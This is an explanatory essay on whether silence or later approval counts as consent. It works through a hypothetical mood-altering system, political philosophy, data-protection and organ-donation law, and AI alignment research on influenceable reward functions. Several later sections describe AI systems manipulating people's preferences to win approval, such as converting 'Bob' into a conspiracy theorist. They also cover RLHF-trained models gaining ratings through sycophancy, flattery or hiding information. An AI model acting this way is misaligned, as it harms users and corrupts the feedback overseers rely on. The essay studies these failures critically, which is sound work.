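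Carla's approval comes from neither source, because she has learned nothing unexpected about the new mood and has no discomfort left to talk herself out of. Her attitude could still change as much as experience ever changes one, and could do so on the first day. The operator can check for this by asking people early as well as late. If people fully approve within hours of the change, before they have spent an evening with friends or a bad week at work in the new mood, their approval can't depend much on what they learned from it.

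## Does silence or later approval count as consent?

An operator that changed the mood of 1,000 people without asking them may want to treat an unused undo button or an approving survey answer as consent, and not only as evidence of what those people think. If either counts as consent, the operator can claim that it had permission, at least to leave the new mood in place.

Approving of something is different from permitting it. A woman may be delighted to come home and find that her neighbour has painted her front door, though she never said he could. Or she may let him paint it because she is tired of arguing, and then hate the colour. So evidence that the 970 silent people like their new mood doesn't settle whether they agreed to the change.

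### A man carried aboard asleep

Philosophers have argued about silent consent for centuries because some held that a government's authority rests on the consent of its people, but hardly anyone had ever expressly consented to be governed. John Locke answered that people consent tacitly, just by staying in the country.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying. Hume argued that remaining on the ship does not show that the man freely accepts the captain's rule.

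The undo button seems to meet this objection, since anyone can safely leave the new mood. But Hume also thought that a person can tacitly consent only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. People born under a government mostly think they owe it obedience by birth, so they don't consent to it by staying. Similarly, a woman who has come to think of the raised mood as simply how she is now doesn't consent to it by not pressing a button.

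Hume also imagines a usurper who keeps such strict order for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even complains. The people still hate him, and they rejoice when an army brings back their old king. Fear kept them quiet without changing how they felt. The intervention changed Carla's feelings, so she might not celebrate if the operator restored her old mood.

Hume thought tacit consent was truest when a foreigner settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. She compares the options before she enters, which none of the 1,000 people could do.

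### Simmons's conditions

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons agrees that few people have tacitly consented to their governments, but thinks that silence can be real consent. In his sense, a person consents when she deliberately and voluntarily gives someone else a right to act where normally only she may act, and takes on a duty not to interfere.

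Simmons's example is a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they are obliged to attend on Tuesday. He sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The table applies them to the undo button, first as it stands and then after an imagined letter telling people that the operator will take silence until 1 June as agreement to keep the new mood.

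| Condition for silence to be consent | Undo button alone | Button and letter |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for her consent | Not met, because nobody told her that not pressing would count as agreeing | Met if she reads the letter |
| She has a definite period in which to object, and knows how | Partly met, because she knows how but there is no period | Met if she reads the letter |
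| She knows when that period ends | Not met | Met if she reads the letter |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met | Met |
| Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her | Met for most people | Met for most people |

People are better off with an undo option that never expires. But without a deadline, there is no point at which their silence counts as an answer, which is partly why an unused undo button alone doesn't show that they endorse the intervention.

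The last condition can be met even if undoing the intervention would return the person to a severe depression, just as a patient can consent to an operation he would die without. In Simmons's examples, the chairman himself penalizes objectors, by demanding that they cut off an arm or by having them dismissed and imprisoned, whereas the operator adds no such penalty.

Suppose the operator sends the letter. Anna reads it and lets 1 June pass, and so gives permission for a mood she had already endorsed. Ben puts the envelope, unread, in the drawer with the button, so he has agreed to nothing. But if he had read the letter, understood it, and let the date pass because he couldn't be bothered to form a view, he would have consented on Simmons's account without endorsing anything, since consent binds a person however he feels about the matter. The philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, quoted in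 *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, gives the same result. Raz counts an omission as consent if the person believes that it will change what someone else is entitled to do, that it will do so because she believes this, and that observers will understand it that way.

Carla also meets all five conditions. She reads the letter, understands it, can easily press the button and knowingly lets the date pass. But Simmons was writing about board members whose minds the chairman had not altered. If the chairman had drugged their water so that any timetable seemed fine to them, they would still be awake, informed and free to object, yet few people would think he had obtained their consent. Simmons's general requirement that consent be voluntary might exclude this case, but he says he can't make it very precise, and his clear example of a violation is a threat of violence.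 It would be safer to add a sixth condition, that what a person is consenting to has not already weakened her ability or inclination to object to it.

Even a valid answer to the letter would come too late to count as consent to the original change. The chairman asked before he moved the meeting, but the operator acted first. A passenger who wakes up at sea may decide that he likes the voyage, but he never agreed to go. Likewise, Anna can permit the operator to leave her mood as it is, and she can forgive it for not asking, but neither would mean that she had agreed to the change.

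Simmons notes that some acts "imply consent" in the sense that they show a person would have consented if asked, but he insists that these are not acts of consent. So an operator who replies that Anna would have said yes has not shown that she consented. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a patient who would have agreed has still operated without permission, although we will probably judge him less harshly than if the patient would have refused.

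### How the law treats people who do nothing

European data protection law mostly does not accept inactivity as consent. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019), the German company Planet49 used a pre-ticked box to ask players of its online promotional games to accept advertising cookies. A federation of consumer organisations challenged this in the German courts, and the EU court held that the box was not enough to establish consent.

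The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2019) summarises the court's reasoning. A player who leaves a pre-ticked box ticked may have ignored the message entirely, so it would be "impossible" to establish objectively whether he had consented. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

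The regulation also requires that people be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which is something like an undo option. But this right can't replace the initial consent, so a company that collected data without asking could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had withdrawn. Actively ticking a box proves that someone did something, but it doesn't prove endorsement, since many people click "accept" to make a banner go away.

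Organ donation law, by contrast, often treats silence as consent. In Wales since 2015, and in England since 2020, the law has deemed most adults who die without recording a decision to have consented. *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011), by the Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, argues that failing to register an objection can be genuine consent. Its conditions resemble Simmons's. People must be fully informed about what their silence means, and registering an objection must not be too burdensome.

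Critics doubt that real systems meet such conditions. Someone may never have heard that silence counts as consent, or may avoid the subject because it means thinking about her own death. The public policy scholar Douglas MacKay rejects two defences of opt-out registration. Michael Gill argues that a policy can respect people's autonomy without their actual consent, and Ben Saunders argues that people do actually consent under an opt-out system if certain conditions are met.

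Gill's defence doesn't require silence to be consent. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who leave no decision would have been willing to donate. Treating silence as a yes goes against the wishes of 40 people, and treating it as a no goes against the wishes of 60. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is better to treat silence as a yes. If taking an unwilling person's organs is more than one and a half times as bad as wasting a willing person's, it is better to treat silence as a no. Anyone who thinks that a person's organs are hers until she gives them away will reject weighing the two mistakes against each other.

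Two safeguards in the Welsh law would matter in the mood case. The law does not deem consent from anyone who, for a significant period before death, lacked the capacity to understand that silence could count as consent. It also lets a relative or close friend object on the basis of what the dead person thought. According to den Hartogh, relatives make the final decision in practically all existing systems, whatever the default. An operator that followed this model would have to ask Carla's family what she used to say about her mood, and whether she can still weigh the question. The main excuse for deeming consent, that the dead can't be asked, doesn't apply to 970 living people.

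### Opt-outs that the owner never chose

European copyright law treats silence as permission to use web pages for training AI models. Anyone may copy text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. Websites mostly do so in robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated crawlers may visit. Whether a site blocks crawlers there therefore appears to show whether it objects.

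In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. He compared each opt-out with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use, to find out who had written it. Few sites had opt-outs, from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Most Czech opt-outs from AI training come from one shop platform, Shoptet. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops, apparently from a single update. Shoptet preselects this setting, and about 60% of its Czech shops carried the line in October. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

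Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% on the Polish, Hungarian and German lists. On those three, files specific to one site were the most common source, though Lawenda's checks suggest that software generated many of those too. His lists also overstate the role of defaults, because they come from an archive that misses sites blocking its crawler. In a random sample of all Slovak domains, defaults produced 30% of opt-outs. So platforms set most of the refusals in two countries, or perhaps only in the Czech Republic, and a substantial minority elsewhere.

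Site owners rarely change the platform's default. Among Polish shops on IdoSell, a platform that blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, 95.2% had the block. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% had done so. If the two groups of owners were alike, at least 93 in 100 would keep whichever default they were given. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since they run different businesses on different platforms, but the gap between the two rates is even wider than in the pension studies.

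Lawenda calls these signals "delegated consent" because a platform sets them for its users. Without knowing it, a Czech candle seller may have refused AI training and a Hungarian one on another platform may have allowed it. Some site owners may have seen the setting and agreed with it, and Lawenda suggests surveying them to find out. Site owners also often don't hold the rights to what appears on their sites, and courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision. A platform could avoid the question by asking each new customer, as the internet company Cloudflare does with new domains.

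An opt-out from training is also a poor undo option. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, point out that opting out has no effect on a model that has already learned from the work, and that crawlers sometimes ignore opt-outs. An illustrator who knows this may not bother to opt out even if she strongly objects, so her silence is even weaker evidence of endorsement than Ben's.

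### Permission that arrives afterwards

If silence can't justify the mood change, perhaps later approval can. Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, uses future-oriented consent to explain why parents may restrict their children. A mother who makes her son go to the dentist is betting that he will one day see that she was right. Dworkin means this to limit parents' power, since it rules out restrictions the child will never have reason to welcome. An operator could make the same bet about 1,000 adults, and might point out that some patients later approve even of compulsory hospital admission.

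In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter accepts that later consent can sometimes justify interfering with a person, but not when the interference itself produced the consent. Otherwise a kidnapper could justify the kidnapping by giving his victims a pill that made them grateful. The mood system may have done something similar to Carla. Engineers face a version of this problem when a machine learns from preferences that it has altered.

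Read literally, Carter's exclusion covers too much. Some of the Afghan employees approved of the savings account because being enrolled in it showed them that they could afford to save. That seems a good way to come to approve of something, so we need to know how the intervention produced the approval.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes one suspect way of coming to approve of a change. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available without the person intending it, unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. One way to recognise adaptive preferences is to change the options back. Suppose a firm moves a man to another city, and he later says he prefers it there. If he moves back and at once prefers his old city, his preference was adjusting to where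 he lived. If he still misses the new city, he probably learned something by living there.

This test would work on people who adapt to whichever mood they have. It would not work on Carla if the change had permanently removed her objection, and neither would restoring the old mood for a fortnight.

Ronald Dworkin argues in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that a change can't make someone's life better unless she endorses it, and that her endorsement doesn't count if the means of producing it left her less able to reflect on the merits of the change. On this view, a man whom the state frightened into embracing a religion has not gained from his conversion, even if he is now sincere.

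This condition would rule out approval from the Parkinson's patient with lasting mania and from someone whose treatment had left her apathetic. Carla's case is harder. She may reason as well as ever about her job or an election, and she can still list her old reasons for wanting to go back, but they no longer move her. Her critical judgement is intact if it is only the ability to follow an argument, but if it includes caring about the considerations on each side, the change has damaged it on the very question the operator is asking. The second view seems better, because we wouldn't trust a juror whom someone had made indifferent to the evidence for the defence, however clever she was.

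In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) proposes, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not resist the way she acquired it once she paid attention to that process, and if nothing distorted her reflection on it. A woman might enjoy her new mood every day and still be appalled to learn that the system had produced it by dulling her regret, in which case her preference for the mood would not count as her own. Carla, though, would hear the same news calmly, since whatever dulled her objection to the mood may well have dulled her objection to being changed in this way. Christman's requirement of undistorted reflection is meant for such cases, but to apply it we again have to decide whether her judgement is impaired.

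Donald Bruckner replies to this tradition in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). He argues that many preferences that adapted to circumstances are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference separates the good ones from the bad. This is plausible in ordinary life, since everyone's tastes develop around what is available. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and come to love it, and that love still counts even though she would rather have kept running at the time.

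Bruckner's argument gives the operator a reason not to force the old mood back on people who have adapted to the new one and are glad of it. It doesn't justify having changed them, just as the swimmer's happiness doesn't justify injuring people's knees. And because the argument depends on the person's own appraisal, we can't rely on it when the change has altered that appraisal.

### What about education?

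The best objection to all these conditions is that education shapes the people who later approve of it. An adult who is glad that she learned to read thinks so partly because of her schooling, and she no longer holds the view she had at six, when she wanted to stay at home. Discarding her approval for that reason would mean discarding almost everyone's approval of their upbringing, but if we accept it, the operator will ask why it should not accept Carla's.

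Good teaching gives a pupil reasons she can check without relying on her teacher, and it makes her better at finding fault, including with the school. Many educated people say their schooling was dreadful. An intervention that removes the wish to reverse it has that effect on everyone, whether or not it was good for them.

Suppose that a year of compulsory music lessons suits 50 of 100 pupils and wastes the time of the rest. Of the pupils it suits, 45 later approve of the lessons, as do 10 of the others. Approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so it raises the chance that the lessons suited a given pupil from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that a mood change also suits 50 of 100 people but removes everyone's wish to go back. All 100 approve, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. Approval is much stronger evidence in the case of the lessons, even though only 55% of pupils approve.

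The same distinction applies whether a teacher or a machine makes the change. A school that punishes doubt and hides the alternatives may produce few critics, and its former pupils' gratitude is weak evidence for the same reason as Carla's. But it is not always a bad sign when a treatment removes the wish to undo it. A severely depressed man may refuse help because he is certain nothing can improve, and lose that certainty when the treatment works. If he can now consider going back, understands what it would be like and has reasons for not wanting to, the treatment has restored the judgement his approval depends on.

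Even at its best, the example of education doesn't give the operator permission to intervene. Adults decide for a six-year-old because she can't yet decide for herself and somebody has to, but the operator could have asked the 1,000 adults before it changed anything.

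## What can an AI system infer when nobody intervenes?

Engineers already build machines that learn when people don't intervene. For example, a person watches a robot arm carry a cup across a table and can take hold of the arm at any moment. If she doesn't, the robot's software may treat that as a sign that the movement was good enough. The operator of the mood system would be drawing the same conclusion from 970 unused buttons, but the system had already changed the people who didn't press them.

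### Robots that people leave alone

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) describes how Spencer and colleagues constrain a robot's estimate of how well it behaved, using both when a person steps in and when she doesn't. This makes sense if she would have stepped in had anything been wrong.

But people differ in what they mean by saying nothing. One dog trainer gives a biscuit for every correct move and ignores mistakes, while another scolds mistakes and ignores correct moves. Silence probably means a mistake with the first trainer and a correct move with the second. If a robot is equally likely to have either kind of trainer, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The robot could find out which kind it has by making a deliberate mistake and watching the response. The mood operator can't easily run this test, because it would have to give people a mood it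 knew was bad.

Korkmaz and Bıyık modelled when a person steps in, and Wang adapts their model as a point of comparison. In the adapted version,

probability of stepping in = Φ((V_h − V_r − c) ÷ σ)

V_h is the value of what the person would prefer, V_r is the value she expects from the robot, and c is how much V_h must exceed V_r before she is likely to act. σ measures how erratic her decisions are. Φ turns the result into the probability that she acts, which is 50% when V_h − V_r equals c.

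Suppose c and σ are both 2. If the robot does as well as she would like, she leaves it alone 84% of the time, and if it does 5 points worse, only 7% of the time. Her silence has a likelihood ratio of about 12.6, which raises the probability that the robot is doing well from 50% to 93%. Now suppose that she is tired and would have to cross the room, so that c is 8. She almost always leaves the robot alone if it does well, but also does so 93% of the time if it does 5 points worse. The ratio falls to 1.07, and the probability rises only to 52%. A robot that had learned the threshold from alert people would greatly overestimate how well it was doing with her.

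Her decisions about stepping in depend only on how far the gap in value exceeds her threshold. A 6-point improvement in the robot would have the same effect on how often she steps in as a 6-point rise in her threshold. When she does take hold of the arm, her movements help show what she wanted, but a person who never steps in provides no corrections. Ben has a high threshold. The mood change may have raised Carla's threshold or narrowed the gap she perceives, and the log would look the same in either case.

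Wang's own method treats the silence before an intervention quite differently. Psychological work suggests that people judge an action continuously and step in once the errors build up. One version of the method therefore assumes that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until she acts, and another that it rises to a peak and then declines. The last silent moment before she steps in is then the one she liked least, though a simpler method might count it as approval.

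The data were 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the moments before an intervention helped to predict when people would step in, and comparing a person's correction with the robot's plan helped to identify the person's goal. Combining the two comparisons worked well for both tasks, even for people whose data were not used in training. By the same reasoning, the 30 people who pressed undo may have disliked their new mood more and more for months while the log recorded nothing from them. But the method can reinterpret silence only after someone has stepped in, so it can't be applied to the 970 who did not press undo.

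### Doing nothing as one of the options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one formula for nearly everything a person might do in front of a robot, including nothing. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen written down. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

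Here r(c) is the reward the person gets from what the robot will do if she chooses c. The number β measures how rational she is. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she always picks the best option. A robot can start with a range of guesses about what she values and use Bayes' rule to favour the guesses that make her choice likely.

A person with access to a robot's off switch can press it or do nothing. Pressing it means choosing what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing means choosing whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing therefore reveals that she prefers the first to the second, and doing nothing reveals the reverse. With these two options, the formula is the one for the noisily rational human in the off-switch game. If she were perfectly rational, doing nothing even once would rule out every theory of her values on which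 stopping was better.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot has to guess the person's set of options and may guess wrong. If she was in the kitchen and didn't see the robot, her only option was to do nothing. The formula then divides exp(β × r) by itself, which gives her silence a probability of 1 whatever she values, so it carries no information. A robot that assumed she was choosing between two options would still update its beliefs.

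A robot that assumes people are always watching can read far too much into their silence. Suppose an attentive person lets a good action go ahead 98% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, but people are watching only one time in ten. The robot will treat silence as having a likelihood ratio of 49, and will raise a 50% estimate that its action was good to 98%. Once inattention is included, people leave good actions alone 99.8% of the time and bad ones 90.2% of the time, so the ratio is 1.11 and the estimate should be 52.5%.

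The robot can also be wrong about what she expected to happen. She may have left it alone because she thought it would stop by itself. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, reduce both problems by giving the operator a headset that draws the robot's planned movement in the air in front of her and updates it every half second. If she doesn't like the plan, she holds down a trigger and moves the arm herself. The software keeps showing what it would have done, counts these plans as rejected while she has control, and counts the latest plan as accepted when she lets go.

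In tests on four tasks such as folding a towel, this raised a robot's average success rate to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for an older method of learning from corrections. With a second kind of control software, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better interpreting silence, since the robots also learned from earlier and cleaner corrections. But letting go of the trigger is much better evidence of acceptance than an untouched button, because the operator has just been watching and has to do something to accept. Some labels may still be wrong, for instance if she keeps holding the trigger only to finish a movement while the software displays a good plan.

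Jeon and colleagues also describe research in which a robot learns from the state of a room before it has done anything. If shoes are lined up at the door, somebody probably put them there because they wanted them there. This inference depends on people having arranged the room. If the robot lined the shoes up yesterday, finding them in a row today shows only that nobody has moved them. Similarly, the mood system would be wrong to treat 970 cheerful people as evidence that people like to be cheerful, because the system made them cheerful.

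Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why it is hard for a machine to learn a person's biases along with her preferences and correct for them. People make systematic mistakes, which random noise doesn't capture, and any list of known biases may leave some out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that picking the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough either, because simplicity alone doesn't rule out absurd explanations, such as that she is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible. In the mood case, "she likes it and would press if she didn't" and "she dislikes it and never presses anything" both fully explain an unused button.

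### Bob and the conspiracy theories

So far the person's values have stayed the same while the machine tried to work them out. Engineers usually describe a learning machine's task as a Markov decision process, in which the machine takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to another state. A fixed reward function determines the reward for each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change. The person has a "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she judges the machine, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move her from one state to another. Each reward function rates every step, including steps she experiences in a different cognitive state.

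In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he is his natural self in the next round. The two Bobs value the two actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

The natural Bob doesn't want the system ever to show him conspiracies, even if he came to enjoy them. The conspiracist Bob wants to see them always, even if he stopped believing them. Over ten rounds, starting with the natural Bob, the totals depend on whose judgement counts:

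| Who judges | Never shows conspiracies | Always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob judges all ten rounds | 100 | −1,000 |
| Conspiracist Bob judges all ten rounds | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each round, Bob as he is in that round | 100 | 800 |
| At the end, Bob as he has become | 100 | 1,000 |

Judging by the final Bob effectively licenses manipulation, although it seems reasonable because people often understand an experience better afterwards. The system can decide whether the final Bob is one who gives 100 or one who gives 1,000, so even in a single round it does better by showing him the conspiracies. The score ignores how the first Bob felt about it.

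Letting Bob judge each round as he lives it doesn't prevent this. The system loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so changing him is worthwhile whenever there are more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems do roughly this when engineers train them to maximise clicks over a long period, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

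If Bob had an undo button, he would leave it alone after becoming a conspiracist because he would judge that the system served him well, even if he hadn't forgotten the button or put off using it. He might even remember that he once would have been horrified.

### Asking Bob again

A cautious designer might have the system ask Bob what he wants at the start and stick to his answer. If it asks the natural Bob, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it asks, it will keep showing him conspiracies, and if he drifts back to his old self, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose developers fit it to a user's current preferences. If the user approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

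The designer could update the answer by asking Bob every month, but once Bob has changed, he will ask to stay as he is. Suppose that each month there is a 1% chance that something outside the system, such as a friend's message, turns the natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would be back to normal the next month, so he would be a conspiracy theorist only about 1% of the time. But if the system asks him while he is one, he will request conspiracy content, which will keep him that way. Even though the system always does what Bob asks, there is a 45% chance that after five years he has become a conspiracy theorist and stayed one.

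An operator who surveyed people every year about their new mood would run the same risk, because Carla would keep repeating the first answer she gave after the change.

### The same numbers, the opposite verdict

Most readers will side with the natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she hates being nudged. Once she has exercised, she has lots of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't want it. But in this case many people would trust the Diana who has exercised more, although others would say a tired woman is entitled to be left alone.

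An AI system can't distinguish Diana from Bob using only the two reward functions, the actions and how one state leads to another. So if we think the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana, no general rule based only on those facts will be right in both cases. The severely depressed man who loses his certainty that nothing can improve is like Diana, and Carla may be like Bob. The log of button presses contains even less information than the two reward functions.

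Some critics may reply that if the numbers are right, the system should convert Bob, because he gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses at the start. This assumes that we can add up rewards over time and that 100 points to one Bob are worth the same as 100 to the other, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Critics might also say that if the natural Bob minded enough, he would have scored conversion low enough to outweigh all the later rounds. But he would have to know how many rounds there were and how highly his later self would rate them. The conspiracist Bob could also raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have any reason to stop.

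Assuming that Bob has a single true set of values for the machine to find doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues allow that such values might exist, but don't expect anyone to have access to them. Either the machine would need a perfect theory of human error, or Bob would have to judge as if he were fully informed, calm and impartial, a state that no actual person reaches. Existing methods learn a mixture of preferences, beliefs and passing states. For instance, a machine may conclude that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

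### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that a designer might adopt, testing them on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

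| Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Pays the system to create people who are easy to please |
| The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracist if he began as one | Pushes him into poetry | Prevents changes of mind |
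| The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping people to change for the better |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any action |
| The person now, about this step only | Leaves him alone, unless something else converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores later harm |
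| One version that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any action |

Derek's case shows that a system can change a person even when it serves only his original wishes. The system pushes him into poetry because he wanted to be a poet, and keeps pushing after he has come to hate it. If the system is judged by the final Derek's wishes instead, it keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. Derek is ambitious when he isn't writing, so this timing means he will approve of all those poems when he judges the system.

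These toy examples with invented numbers prove that each rule can go wrong or forbid too much, but they don't show how often that would happen with real people.

Making the system short-sighted is a popular remedy. A system that optimizes only for the next moment has no reason to change anyone for later gain, so it leaves the natural Bob alone. But some influence works immediately. Clickbait, for example, brings in clicks today and loses the reader's trust later, and a short-sighted system ignores the second effect. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead may also discover how to make people addicted.

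Sometimes influencing a person is the better policy only if the system plans a moderate number of steps ahead. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, changing a person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gives a reward of 9 that falls by 1 each step, while leaving him alone gives 1 point a step. Changing him is better if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, and worse at any other length. Whether a mood system has an incentive to remove people's objections could similarly depend on whether its operator counts button presses after a month or after ten years.

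### Letting every version of the person object

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

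Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracies once in ten rounds. The natural Bob scores this at 9 × 10 − 100 = −10 and doing nothing at 100, so he blocks it, however much the conspiracist Bob would enjoy it. The rule would also block the mood change for Carla, because the Carla of last year objected. An approving survey a year later wouldn't change that, because her earlier objection still counts. The rule would allow the change for Anna if she would have welcomed it beforehand and no other version of her that the system could produce would object.

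The drawback is that doing nothing always passes, and often nothing else does. A single version's objection is enough to block an intervention, even if nobody would want to consult that version. The tired Diana blocks the trainer. The depressed man, certain that nothing can improve, would block his treatment if he rated it below being left alone. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he would block an attempt to talk him out of it. Under such vetoes, people stay as chance and other people have made them.

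The rule also requires a definition of doing nothing. This is easy for a button that changes moods but hard for a news feed, because any order of the stories influences readers. Carroll and colleagues admit that such baselines are hard to define. They conclude that designers must choose between caution that may amount to inaction and openly deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

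The rule's most useful feature may be that it requires an operator to know people's objections before acting. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could learn how people's judgements change by studying many different people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state judge alike. The mood operator could then use the first 1,000 people to estimate how the next million would judge the change before and after it. But the operator could also use these estimates to find the people whose objections were easiest to remove.

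### Machines that learn from approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training language models on people's ratings, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. Carroll and colleagues think this most resembles letting the final Bob judge, although they had to simplify the method to make the comparison. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so it has already affected them. Without special measures, a model can get higher ratings by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

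They cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2023) on sycophancy, the tendency of models to say what users want to hear, as an existing example. Their theory would predict sycophancy, but this doesn't prove that the theory explains it, because flattery can win ratings without changing what anyone wants. Flattery and changed values need different remedies, since a rater who has only been flattered would revise the rating on learning the truth, whereas the conspiracist Bob would not.

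Training on a signal also makes it less reliable. Suppose that at first people approve of 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so that approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. The developer then trains the model to produce more of whatever people approve of. Bad answers that people see through will become rarer, so more of the remaining bad answers will be ones that please them. If people approve of 75% of bad answers after training, the ratio is only 1.07. The approval rate has risen, which looks like progress, but approval is now almost no evidence that an answer is good. Unused undo buttons would become weaker evidence in the same way if a system learned from them.

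Evidence from social media also suggests that people can keep using a system that makes them less happy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a randomised study that removed people's access to Facebook before the 2018 American election. They became less politically polarised, read less news and reported higher well-being. Anyone who had inferred from the participants' earlier use that Facebook was good for them would have been wrong on average, at least judging by their later reports. The study doesn't show why they had kept using it. They may have done so out of habit, or they may have valued the news more than feeling better.

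Kanwal and Tran also mention a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what they saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. Neither study involved a chatbot, and the second measured what people wrote, which may not be how they felt. But they show that a system can affect moods on a large scale without anybody asking for it.

### Limits on how a system may change people

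Kanwal and Tran object that the demand for unanimity among a person's possible selves collapses into doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable, since every tool shapes what its users come to want, and propose to govern it. A system would try to improve people's well-being as best it could estimate it, but only within limits on how it may change them. They suggest five:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values against one another for long.
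- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

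Carla is a hard test for these limits. She approves in retrospect because the proposal measures endorsement by her preferences at the end, the same standard that let the system convert Bob. She has no false beliefs, since she knows what the button does and what she used to think. Her inner life may even have become more coherent, because an objection that used to trouble her is gone.

Bounded influence might catch the change, depending on how the operator measures it. If the operator compares all of Carla's preferences before and after, the loss of one objection may be a tiny difference, smaller than the effect of a good book. A limit strict enough to forbid it would also forbid a great deal of ordinary learning. If the operator measures only her willingness to undo the change, the difference is enormous, but the operator has then already identified the preference that matters. Kanwal and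 Tran also say that one part of the formula limits the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any time, so a system could move a person the whole permitted distance in one step.

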